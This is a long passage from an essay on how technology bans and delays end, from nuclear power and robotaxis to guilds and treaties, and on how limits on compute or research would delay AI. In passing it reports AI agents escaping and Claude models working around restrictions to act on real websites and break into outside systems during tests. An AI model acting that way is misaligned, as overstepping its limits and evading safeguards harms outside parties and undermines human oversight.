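*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly records from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The study put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. It estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published version, Jarvis (2022), lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

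Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident and reduced nuclear waste. The study concludes that these benefits were far smaller than the costs, unless one greatly overestimates the danger. Yet in a 2015 survey 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. People remember Fukushima, but nobody can identify which people died because coal plants ran longer.

### Restarts and new reactors

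Several countries have begun to reverse these decisions. In May 2025, Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power. Japan shut all its reactors after the Fukushima accident. In January 2026, nearly 15 years later, the plant's owner restarted a reactor at another site, its first restart since the accident. Ontario approved construction of a small reactor in May 2025, and Britain committed to a large new plant that July. According to McKinsey, about half of the reactors that have recently started supplying power are in China.

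American companies are trying to reopen closed nuclear plants. In August 2025 regulators cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operating status. At Three Mile Island, the owner of the undamaged reactor, which closed for the second time in 2019, plans to restart it in 2027 and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons that American plants have been retiring. At this site, weak economics explains a longer closure than the accident, which kept the reactor shut for six years.

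### Telling an accident's effect from a trend

The best evidence would be a plan from before the accident. If a utility had decided in February 1979 to order a reactor and dropped the idea in April because of Three Mile Island, the accident would clearly have mattered. Without such a plan, one can compare a place where the rules tightened with a similar place where they did not:

effect of the restriction = change where rules tightened − change where they did not

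Grabowski and colleagues did this with Britain. The comparison works only if the two places would otherwise have changed in the same way, and it still leaves open whether the accident caused the restriction. Drafts and minutes can help show whether it did. A rule that deals with the exact fault behind an accident probably came from it, while the accident may only have provided the occasion to pass a bill that a senator had been promoting for years. If the rule would have been adopted anyway, the accident is responsible only for how much earlier it came.

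By these standards, the escape of OpenAI's agents did not start the 2026 calls to slow AI development, since Anthropic had called for a slowdown a month earlier. The July incident may have persuaded more people to sign the employees' letter, but to tell, we would need to know how many had already agreed to sign before it happened.

### Waymo and California's freeways

On November 11, 2026, California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways. Several of the cars had entered a stretch that was closed for construction, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The rule closely matches the incident, since the state had previously allowed the cars on freeways and still allowed them on city streets.

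Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on November 18, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

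In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that figure held on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers would cause more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and the analysis ends in June 2026, so most of those miles were probably on city streets. A car that ignores a road closure at freeway speed could also kill several people at once, and a good average is weak evidence about the risk of such rare failures.

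Waymo's competitor Cruise faced much worse consequences after an earlier accident. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The accident and its aftermath ended Cruise's service but did not stop robotaxis in general, since Waymo kept expanding.

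### Anthropic's tests without the internet

The company Anthropic imposed the other AI restriction on its own tests. In October 2026 it disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes the effects as minimal, but the company still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

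Anthropic had already disclosed four cases that summer in which models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. As at Three Mile Island, people had relied on a safeguard without checking well enough that it was working.

The suspension deals directly with the fault, and Anthropic announced it together with the incidents, so there is little doubt that the incidents caused it. There would be more doubt if a dated plan showed that Anthropic was going to move its tests offline anyway, or if there were evidence that companies without such incidents were doing the same.

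It is less clear that the suspension delays AI. Anthropic can lift it at any time and can still train and sell models. The suspension could slow testing, because engineers would have to build realistic copies of websites. If Anthropic still kept to its release dates, it would know less about how its models behave on the real internet when customers started using them.

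## What ends a delay and what could make it permanent

A delay can end when a company lifts a restriction it placed on itself. Other delays end because the people responsible for them cannot stop an outsider from going ahead. Many writers on AI think such outsiders make a lasting ban impossible, though a few think a ban, or a stagnant society, could last for centuries or even permanently.

### The argument that bans are futile

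Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known version of the argument against bans in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected machines or enhanced humans to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, after which progress would be too fast for people to control. He wrote that if this could happen, it would, even if every government was terrified of it. He argued that automation brings so much economic and military advantage that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

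A single holdout is enough to start the process, because once it has the technology, everyone else must follow or fall behind. Suppose that each government able to develop a banned technology has a 2% chance per year of breaking the ban, whatever the others do. With *n* such governments, the chance that the ban survives for *t* years is 0.98^(*nt*):

| Governments that could break the ban | Even odds of a break within | Chance the ban survives 50 years |
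|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 years | 36% |
| 3 | 11 years | 5% |
| 5 | 7 years | 0.6% |

The 2% defection rate is made up, but the number of governments matters a great deal whatever the rate. Only governments that could develop the technology count, and those that don't decide independently of each other count as one. Much of the disagreement about lasting bans is over how many governments that leaves.

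The holdout must also gain something its rivals cannot do without. Britain and France carried on with Concorde after the United States gave up its own supersonic airliner, and no American company felt a need to catch up. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that win wars or markets. He offered no historical cases, so his claim about AI was a prediction. The companies that kept training after the 2023 letter behaved as he expected, but nobody has yet tried an enforced ban.

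### Why people resist new technology

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has studied the people who try to stop new technology and why they so often fail. His work on how technological progress sustains growth earned him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025).

In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), Mokyr observes that markets give people no way to vote against a product. Somebody who likes a new machine can buy it, but somebody who stands to lose from it can only decline to buy, which does not stop anyone else. People who expect to lose therefore try to move the decision out of the market. Mokyr writes society's decision as

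decision = *a* × market + *b* × authorities + (1 − *a* − *b*) × voters

where *a* is the share of decisions that society leaves to buyers and sellers, and *b* is the share it gives to bodies such as courts, parliaments and expert panels. Opponents of a technology try to make *a* smaller. The American ballot measures on data centres, for example, gave voters some of the decisions that companies used to make.

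Owners of old machines resist new ones less often than one might expect, because they can invest in them. Lancashire mill owners who had relied on water power, for example, bought steam engines. An older craftsman cannot exchange a lifetime's skill so easily. Mokyr thinks this is why many European craft guilds became hostile to invention. The guilds fixed prices, so an inventor could not undersell other members, and they set rules for how to make each product and who could enter the trade. The historian S. R. Epstein has defended the guilds, pointing out that they also passed technical knowledge between generations.

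A guild's resistance could end quickly when a stronger authority wanted the invention. In the 1560s Parisian armourers stopped three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet, until King Charles IX overruled them. Viennese cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet in 1855 because he made bentwood furniture without belonging to their guild. The suit failed after his workshop became an "Imperial privileged factory".

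Foreign competition can also end a delay, since customers can buy from abroad what a guild or union has blocked at home. Mokyr considers an open economy by far the best guarantee of up-to-date technology. It is not essential, though, since Britain until the 1840s and the United States in the late nineteenth century were both very inventive while protecting their industries from imports.

### Cardwell's law and Europe's disunity

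*Cardwell's law*, named after the historian of technology Donald Cardwell, is the observation that no single society has stayed technologically creative for long. Mokyr argues that this happens because every successful technology creates a group who would lose from the next one, and that sooner or later such groups gain enough political power to stop progress.

Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, tested the idea with a simulation in which random events change the odds of later ones. Under fairly general conditions, an isolated economy always ended up stagnating permanently. Progress continued in a world of competing economies.

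Having many economies would not be enough to prevent permanent stagnation if they did not compete. If each of ten isolated economies had a 1% chance per year of stagnating for good, there would be only a 6% chance that at least one was still creative after 500 years. Rivals have to push a stagnant economy to innovate again. The simulation shows that this explanation is internally consistent, but it uses no historical data.

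The historical evidence comes mainly from Europe, which no ruler ever managed to unite. Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, argues that Europe's rulers suffered from a "coordination failure". They could have stamped out an unwelcome idea only if they had all agreed to suppress it, and they rarely did. In 1723 the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave the country or hang. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and the next king invited him back in 1740. Johann Becher, a German engineer and alchemist, moved from one court to another whenever his enemies got the better of him. Publishers in Leiden and Strasbourg also printed works by Galileo that the Italian authorities had banned, according to Mokyr's article for VoxEU.

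Mokyr collected the biographies of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. He reasoned that if many of them had moved to escape persecution, later generations should have moved less as persecution eased. The average number of moves fell from 4.8 for people born between 1500 and 1550 to 3.3 for those born between 1650 and 1700.

The decline fits his argument, but people also moved to study or find work, and the count includes moves within a country. Italy was also badly divided, yet its scientists moved only 3.3 times on average, compared with 5.1 for Germans. The data cover mostly scholars, so they are weaker evidence about the craftsmen who built machines.

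A more basic objection is that India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history and had no industrial revolution. Mokyr replies that Europe combined many rulers with a single learned culture. Scholars wrote in Latin and corresponded across borders, so an author whose own king banned a book could still reach readers elsewhere. The size of the market for machines also mattered. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that it was not worth making Watt's steam engine for only three counties, but well worth making it for the whole world.

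This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory harder to test because Europe is the only example of the full combination. Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993) cites China, Russia and the Ottoman Empire as large, closed states that could not stay creative in the long run. Yasheng Huang's count of Chinese inventions also peaks when rival kingdoms divided the country, though that count has problems.

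### How past delays ended

If disunity ends delays, delays that depended on several independent authorities should have been short. The table lists some of the main delays covered so far and how many authorities kept each one going.

| Delay | Length | What ended it | Authorities keeping it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules | Perhaps a few hundred scientists, with a handful of funders |
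| Google's public chatbot | Under 2 years | A competitor's chatbot | One company |
| New data centres in Singapore | About 3 years | The government allowed limited growth | One government |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | Just over 3 years | The government began reviewing projects individually | One government |
| New GM crops in the European Union | About 6 years | Governments resumed approvals | Several governments in one bloc |
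| Large-scale British AI research | About 10 years | Fear of Japanese competition | One research council |
| Magnetic recording at AT&T | Over 10 years | Captured German machines | One company |
| Civil supersonic flight over the United States | 53 years so far | Not over, but regulators have proposed a noise limit | One government |
| Better guns in Japan | About 200 years | The arrival of American warships | One ruling regime |
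| Ottoman printing in Turkish | Over 200 years | The sultan's permission | One government, if it was responsible |
| Writing in Greece | About 400 years | An alphabet borrowed from the Phoenicians | None, since nobody had banned it |

Only the pauses on recombinant DNA and GM crops needed several authorities to agree, and both were fairly short. This fits the argument about disunity, but two cases are not much evidence, and the scientists meant the recombinant DNA pause to be brief.

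Five of the delays ended because of a competitor, a foreign threat or an idea from abroad. In five others, the people responsible relented or replaced a ban with rules. Fear of a foreign enemy, which makes rulers adopt technology in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, therefore often ends a delay, but so does a change of mind.

The table cannot show what share of all delays end, because historians mostly write about technologies that eventually arrived, and few people would notice one abandoned for good. The table also overstates how much time the world lost, since other countries carried on with magnetic recording and AI research while one country delayed. Delaying a technology everywhere is much harder than delaying it in one country, unless nearly all the people able to develop it live in the same few places.

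### Whether a few countries could be enough

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues against the view that a long halt to AI would require a world government or a global police state. Matthew Barnett, for instance, expects an indefinite pause to fail without a worldwide police state. Critics like Barnett fear that researchers would move to countries with looser rules, and that better methods would eventually let people build advanced AI on a personal computer.

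Heninger replies that most of the new work in any industry happens in one or a few cities. Such a cluster needs capital, educated workers, reliable courts and the prospect of profit, so it does not automatically reappear elsewhere if regulators destroy it. Other countries find it much easier to copy a technology than to invent it. Strict rules in the leading countries could therefore stop progress in one industry while the rest of the economy carried on.

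Heninger's main example is nuclear power. Someone who learned in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have expected a war or a world dictatorship, but neither happened. He admits that the dates are a little unfair, because they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Construction of the two plants began 35 years apart, and an older reactor project was finished in 2016.

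He adds that the whole world seems to have lost progress, because countries still build reactors based on designs from before 1970. A small experimental molten-salt reactor in China, for example, is modeled on an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969.

Regulation explains only part of the gap. American utilities stopped ordering reactors largely because demand for electricity slowed, and old designs may also survive because they work well. China, South Korea and France kept building reactors, which suggests that American rules delayed new designs more than they delayed nuclear power itself.

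Heninger's other cases include biological weapons, which no country openly develops. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and secretly continued its programme. Vinge predicted this behaviour, and the technology offered a possible military advantage. The evidence for restraint is better where defiance would have brought little advantage. For example, the Chinese government arrested a researcher in China who had altered the genes of human embryos that became babies.

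Heninger accepts that AI offers a large advantage and that software is easy to copy. But he argues that only a few companies can do the most advanced work at some stages of the supply chain, so governments would have few actors to regulate. He also expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would go to other industries.

### Elites who think alike

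Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed another way for a ban to spread without a world government. He argues that officials, academics and other experts around the world increasingly belong to one community and want one another's respect. A regulator who allows something this community considers reckless loses standing, even if it would benefit the country. Governments therefore adopt similar rules without a treaty.

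If Hanson is right, dozens of governments might behave almost like one. In the earlier calculation, five independent governments have a 0.6% chance of keeping a ban for 50 years, while a single decision-maker has a 36% chance. But a change of opinion among the experts could end the ban everywhere at once.

The evidence consists mostly of examples. Covid vaccines are one of the better ones, because any of several countries could have saved time by deliberately infecting volunteers, and none did. But regulators may have adopted similar rules because they faced the same evidence or feared the same lawsuits, rather than because they were seeking one another's approval.

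There are also large exceptions. Farmers in the Americas plant GM crops that most European governments reject, and France kept its reactors while Germany closed its own, although officials in all these places read much the same research. Nobody has measured how often experts' shared opinions override national interests, so the general theory that they do is still conjecture. It gives little reason to expect an AI ban at present, since the governments of the United States and China have both dismissed calls for a slowdown.

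### What the Baruch Plan required

Governments that do not already agree need a treaty. The most ambitious attempt to put a new technology under worldwide control was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Its inspectors would have had access to every country, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that cheated.

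The plan failed partly over who should go first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Under the American sequence, the Soviets would have had to stop their own project and admit inspectors while the United States still had the weapon. Even after giving up their bombs, the Americans would still have known how to make more. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

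*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that the shock of the bomb made governments seriously discuss ideas they would normally have called naive.

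The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. It also required much less of the superpowers, because they and three other countries could keep their weapons.

A worldwide halt to AI would face the same problem of sequence. If every country froze its AI at the current level, the United States would keep its lead, and China might object as the Soviets did. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would end the American lead, which makes it fairer to China but harder for the United States to accept. Inspectors would also need a way to detect secret work. The Baruch Plan's inspections were never tested, so the plan is better evidence of why countries refuse such agreements than of whether they could enforce one.

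### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom, the philosopher who calculated how many future lives are lost to delay, counts *permanent stagnation* as one kind of existential catastrophe. In it, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. This could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, if progress stopped for good at some level, or if civilisation kept recovering and collapsing again.

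Nobody has observed such an outcome, and the longest delay in the table lasted about 400 years. Heninger says most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which helps little in judging one of 1,000. He doubts that even a police state could maintain a ban that long, because each generation would have to persuade the next to keep it. It is also speculation, but AI could weaken this argument if it let a small group of rulers govern without willing police and soldiers.

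Vinge's later paper *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) considers how progress might stop. In its "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers cannot make good use of faster computers and manufacturers stop improving them. Recent progress in AI has made that future much less likely. Another scenario, the "Wheel of Time", is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. None of Vinge's alternatives involved a successful ban, and he still thought superhuman intelligence was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

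#### Brin's explanation for the missing aliens

The novelist David Brin, who doubts that Asilomar is a model for AI, thinks stagnation may be the normal fate of intelligent species. His Cato Unbound essay *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* is about why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many planets.

Brin argues that once people have farms and metal weapons, a small group can seize power and pass it on to their children. These rulers suppress competition and science because either could produce rivals. Most farming societies on Earth worked this way, and Brin sees the open societies of the past two centuries as a fragile exception. If the same thing happens on other planets, ruling classes there may never allow anyone to explore space.

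Historians have good evidence that hereditary elites ruled most farming societies, but they disagree about how far those elites held back technology. Applying the pattern to other planets is conjecture from a single case. Brin offers it as one of his ten leading explanations, out of more than a hundred he has collected.

#### Hanson's reply

In Cato Unbound's *Slow Growth Is Plenty Fast*, Hanson disputes Brin's history. He cites the economist Gregory Clark, who found that families pass on social status about as strongly in modern societies as in medieval England. If so, a decline in inherited privilege cannot explain why growth sped up. Hanson's objection is open to dispute, because Clark's estimates rely on rare surnames and are much higher than those from ordinary comparisons of parents and children.

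Hanson's main argument does not depend on it. Societies ruled by hereditary elites still innovated, only slowly, and the universe is about 13 billion years old. He calculates how long 1,000 doublings of an economy would take at the speeds humans have already achieved:

| Way of life | Time per doubling | Time for 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 250 million years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
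| Industry | 15 years | 15,000 years |

A thousand doublings would multiply an economy by about 10^300, which is probably impossible, since the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. This limit helps Hanson's case, because a civilisation could become extremely advanced with far fewer doublings. A hundred would multiply its economy by 10^30 and take 100,000 years at the farmers' rate.

The arithmetic applies to slow growth, not to a complete stop like the one in Mokyr's simulation of an isolated economy. For a complete stop to last, rulers would need extraordinarily reliable control of science. Even if the rulers of a whole planet had only a one in 100,000 chance of losing that control each year, they would have an even chance of losing it within about 70,000 years. To explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, the stop would have to last on nearly every inhabited planet, since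 even one expanding civilisation might be visible from far away.

Hanson accepts that slow growth could matter if something usually destroys a civilisation before it has time to advance. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, for example, a civilisation would last 1,000 years on average, enough for one doubling at the farmers' rate. But a farming society would have no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so its risk would probably be much lower.

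## How a limit on compute, power or research delays AI

Most proposed restrictions on AI would last years rather than centuries, and each would limit only some of what developers need. How long a restriction delays AI depends on what developers can still do while it is in force.

*Effective compute* is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer can double it by using twice as many arithmetic operations, or by finding a method that gets the same result from half as many. If training compute grows *h*-fold a year and methods improve *a*-fold, the time needed to multiply effective compute by *G* is

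years = ln *G* ÷ ln(*h* × *a*)

Suppose an ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the ability arrives in about 2.2 years. If a law froze training compute but methods kept improving sixfold a year, the ability would take 3.9 years, a delay of 1.7 years. But researchers need computers to test new methods. If the freeze slowed the improvement in methods to twofold a year, the ability would take 10 years.

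The answer therefore depends mainly on how far better methods need large experiments.

A one-off loss of chips delays AI much less than a freeze does. If developers lost half their computing power and growth then resumed at the old rate, the delay would be ln 2 ÷ ln 24 of a year, or about 11 weeks.

American limits on chip sales to China offer a rough check on how much a compute limit delays AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports Dario Amodei's estimates from January 2025. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the big American companies, and that its model was close to American ones 7 to 10 months older. He also estimated that training costs fell about fourfold a year. If Amodei's figures are right and training compute also grew fourfold a year, the chip shortage would explain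 three to five months of the gap, and something else would have to explain the rest.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window*. If training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, freezing it would delay the ability in the example by three and a half years at the lowest estimate and five months at the highest.

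The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts models that had taken different tests on one scale of ability. Epoch AI, the research group behind this work, explains that it then combines the trend in ability with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger computers. The two effects are difficult to separate because companies have usually adopted both at the same time.

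Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest that methods have recently mattered more. Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from there, it would have passed 10^27 within three years.

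So the training compute of most Claude models has probably grown much more slowly than the example assumes. If it grew 1.5-fold a year while methods improved 16-fold, effective compute would grow 24-fold, but a freeze on training compute would delay the ability by only about four months. This estimate relies on a comparison between two companies, though. And according to a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

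Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can use a lot of computing power to find a method that makes the final training run cheap.

### Whether better methods need large experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute that inventors reported using for each of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers had published a lot about how they trained them. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 (2019) would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of 2023. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips.

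If all 36 innovations were equally useful, losing half of them would cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to about 2.4-fold. If training compute were also frozen, the ability in the example would take 7.7 years to reach. Such a long delay would require a cap far below what any large company uses now.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers, so he missed failed attempts and most later tests on bigger models. He also found that the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs also kept rising, half of the new innovations in 2028 would need more than about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then rule out more of them. But researchers under a cap would waste less computing and look for ideas they could test with little of it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that even the strictest hardware controls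 would not stop language models from improving.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect a bigger slowdown. An earlier study had estimated that AI methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. Researchers limited to small models might therefore invent something like the transformer without learning how valuable it was, and nobody could get its full benefit without a large training run.

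#### A model of slower growth in computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are what limits progress in methods. In their model, efficiency *A* improves at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is the computing used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, *A* ends up growing at a proportional rate, so halving the growth of all computing halves the pace of progress.

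If *E* stops growing altogether, methods improve more and more slowly. Suppose methods are improving sixfold a year when all computing is frozen. According to the equation, a 1,000-fold gain then takes (1,000^β − 1) ÷ (β ln 6) years, which is 5.6 years if β is 0.1, 13 years if it is 0.3 and 34 years if it is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, but β can't be calculated from that ratio alone.

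One model forecasts the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI expected its spending on computing to grow more slowly from about 2028. If it does, AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. For AI to complete tasks of that length 80% of the time, the forecast delay is seven years.

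Progress has since sped up, so those dates are no longer a good guide. The estimated delays also assume that growth in computing caused the growth in task length. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did many other things, including the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, and found that task length rose with training compute roughly as they expected. When they added human researchers to their model of AI progress, halving the growth of computing slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

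The model leaves out AI that does the research itself and keeps improving without more computers. This omission matters much more now than in 2025.

### When AI speeds up the research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

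If AI doubled the pace of research, methods would improve 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, and freezing training compute would delay the ability in the example by only about six months.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. When he counts that computing separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. He uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to

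labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the labour, human or AI, raises the pace by only 46% if the computing stays the same. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, the formula would give less than a fourfold increase in pace without more computing. Tadepalli concludes that governments should restrict the computing that companies use for research.

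OpenAI's experience is closer to his view. The company attributes the steep improvement of its models in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports.

METR did not expect a shortage of computing for experiments to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that it had changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company with enough computing today could still run short if a law stopped it from buying more.

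### Restrictions on chips, electricity and permission

The same formula allows a rough comparison of restrictions. Each row of the table describes a restriction that covers the whole world and that nobody evades:

| What the restriction stops | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly improvement in methods | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4× | 6× | 2.2 |
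| Growth in electricity use | 1.4× | 6× | 3.2 |
| Growth in spending on chips | 1.3× | 6× | 3.4 |
| Growth in training compute | none | 6× | 3.9 |
| All research on methods | 4× | none | 5.0 |
| Growth in training compute, with methods slowing too | none | 2× | 10.0 |

A company with no extra electricity can still replace old chips with more efficient ones. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that leading chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, and assumes that companies replace all their chips every year. If they replaced them more slowly, the delay would be longer. The spending row uses the 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar that Barnett cites. Few actual restrictions are as strict as the limits in the table. For example, if a town votes against a data centre, the company may just build it elsewhere.

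Chips are probably the easiest input to control. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and *The Closing Window* notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Training is easier to restrict than use, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few.

A ban on research, if it worked, would delay AI longer than a freeze on training compute. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need at least some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. But a country might refuse to let inspectors into its military laboratories, and the interviews would achieve little once AI could do the research.

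#### Permission to train

A rule about training has to specify which models it covers. California's safety law covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so it would miss many of Anthropic's 2026 models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has recommended 10^25 instead since June, IT之家 reports. The poster backslashN saw Anthropic's figures as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 10^24, but if methods kept improving sixfold a year, a model within that limit could be as capable as today's 10^26 models in about two and a half years.

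Research continues while Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, they would be about 23% more efficient by the time the run starts. The gain may be smaller, because the company has moved more than 100 specialists to security work, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) reports that Anthropic will review the delay in January and could extend it.

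The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would also delay AI by less than its full length. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster, but the company has to wait 90 days before using it. Its researchers carry on with the old model and lose 18 days' worth of work at the old pace. Making that up takes 15 days at the new pace, so the next model arrives 15 days late. If the new model doubled the pace, the delay would be 45 days.

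#### Permission to deploy

A ban on selling a finished model cuts off income that would have paid for more chips, but it does not directly reduce effective compute, and the company can still use the model in its own research. If the lost income stopped spending on chips from growing, AI development would slow to the pace in the table's third row. A company with patient investors might hardly slow down, but the public would lose the use of the model for as long as the ban lasted.

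### Whether progress would jump after a pause

Some people oppose a pause because they expect progress to catch up suddenly when it ends. They call the unused potential that builds up during the pause an *overhang*.

Suppose a government banned new frontier training for two years but let companies keep buying chips and researching methods. The first training run after the ban could use 16 times as much compute, with methods 36 times as efficient. Effective compute would jump 576-fold at once, and the ability that needs 1,000 times today's level would arrive about two months later, when it would have arrived without the ban. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study.

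AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and better components then allowed it to catch up. It finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record, which hardly changed between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War interrupted attempts at the record, but engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When one was finally put in a record-breaking car, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend.

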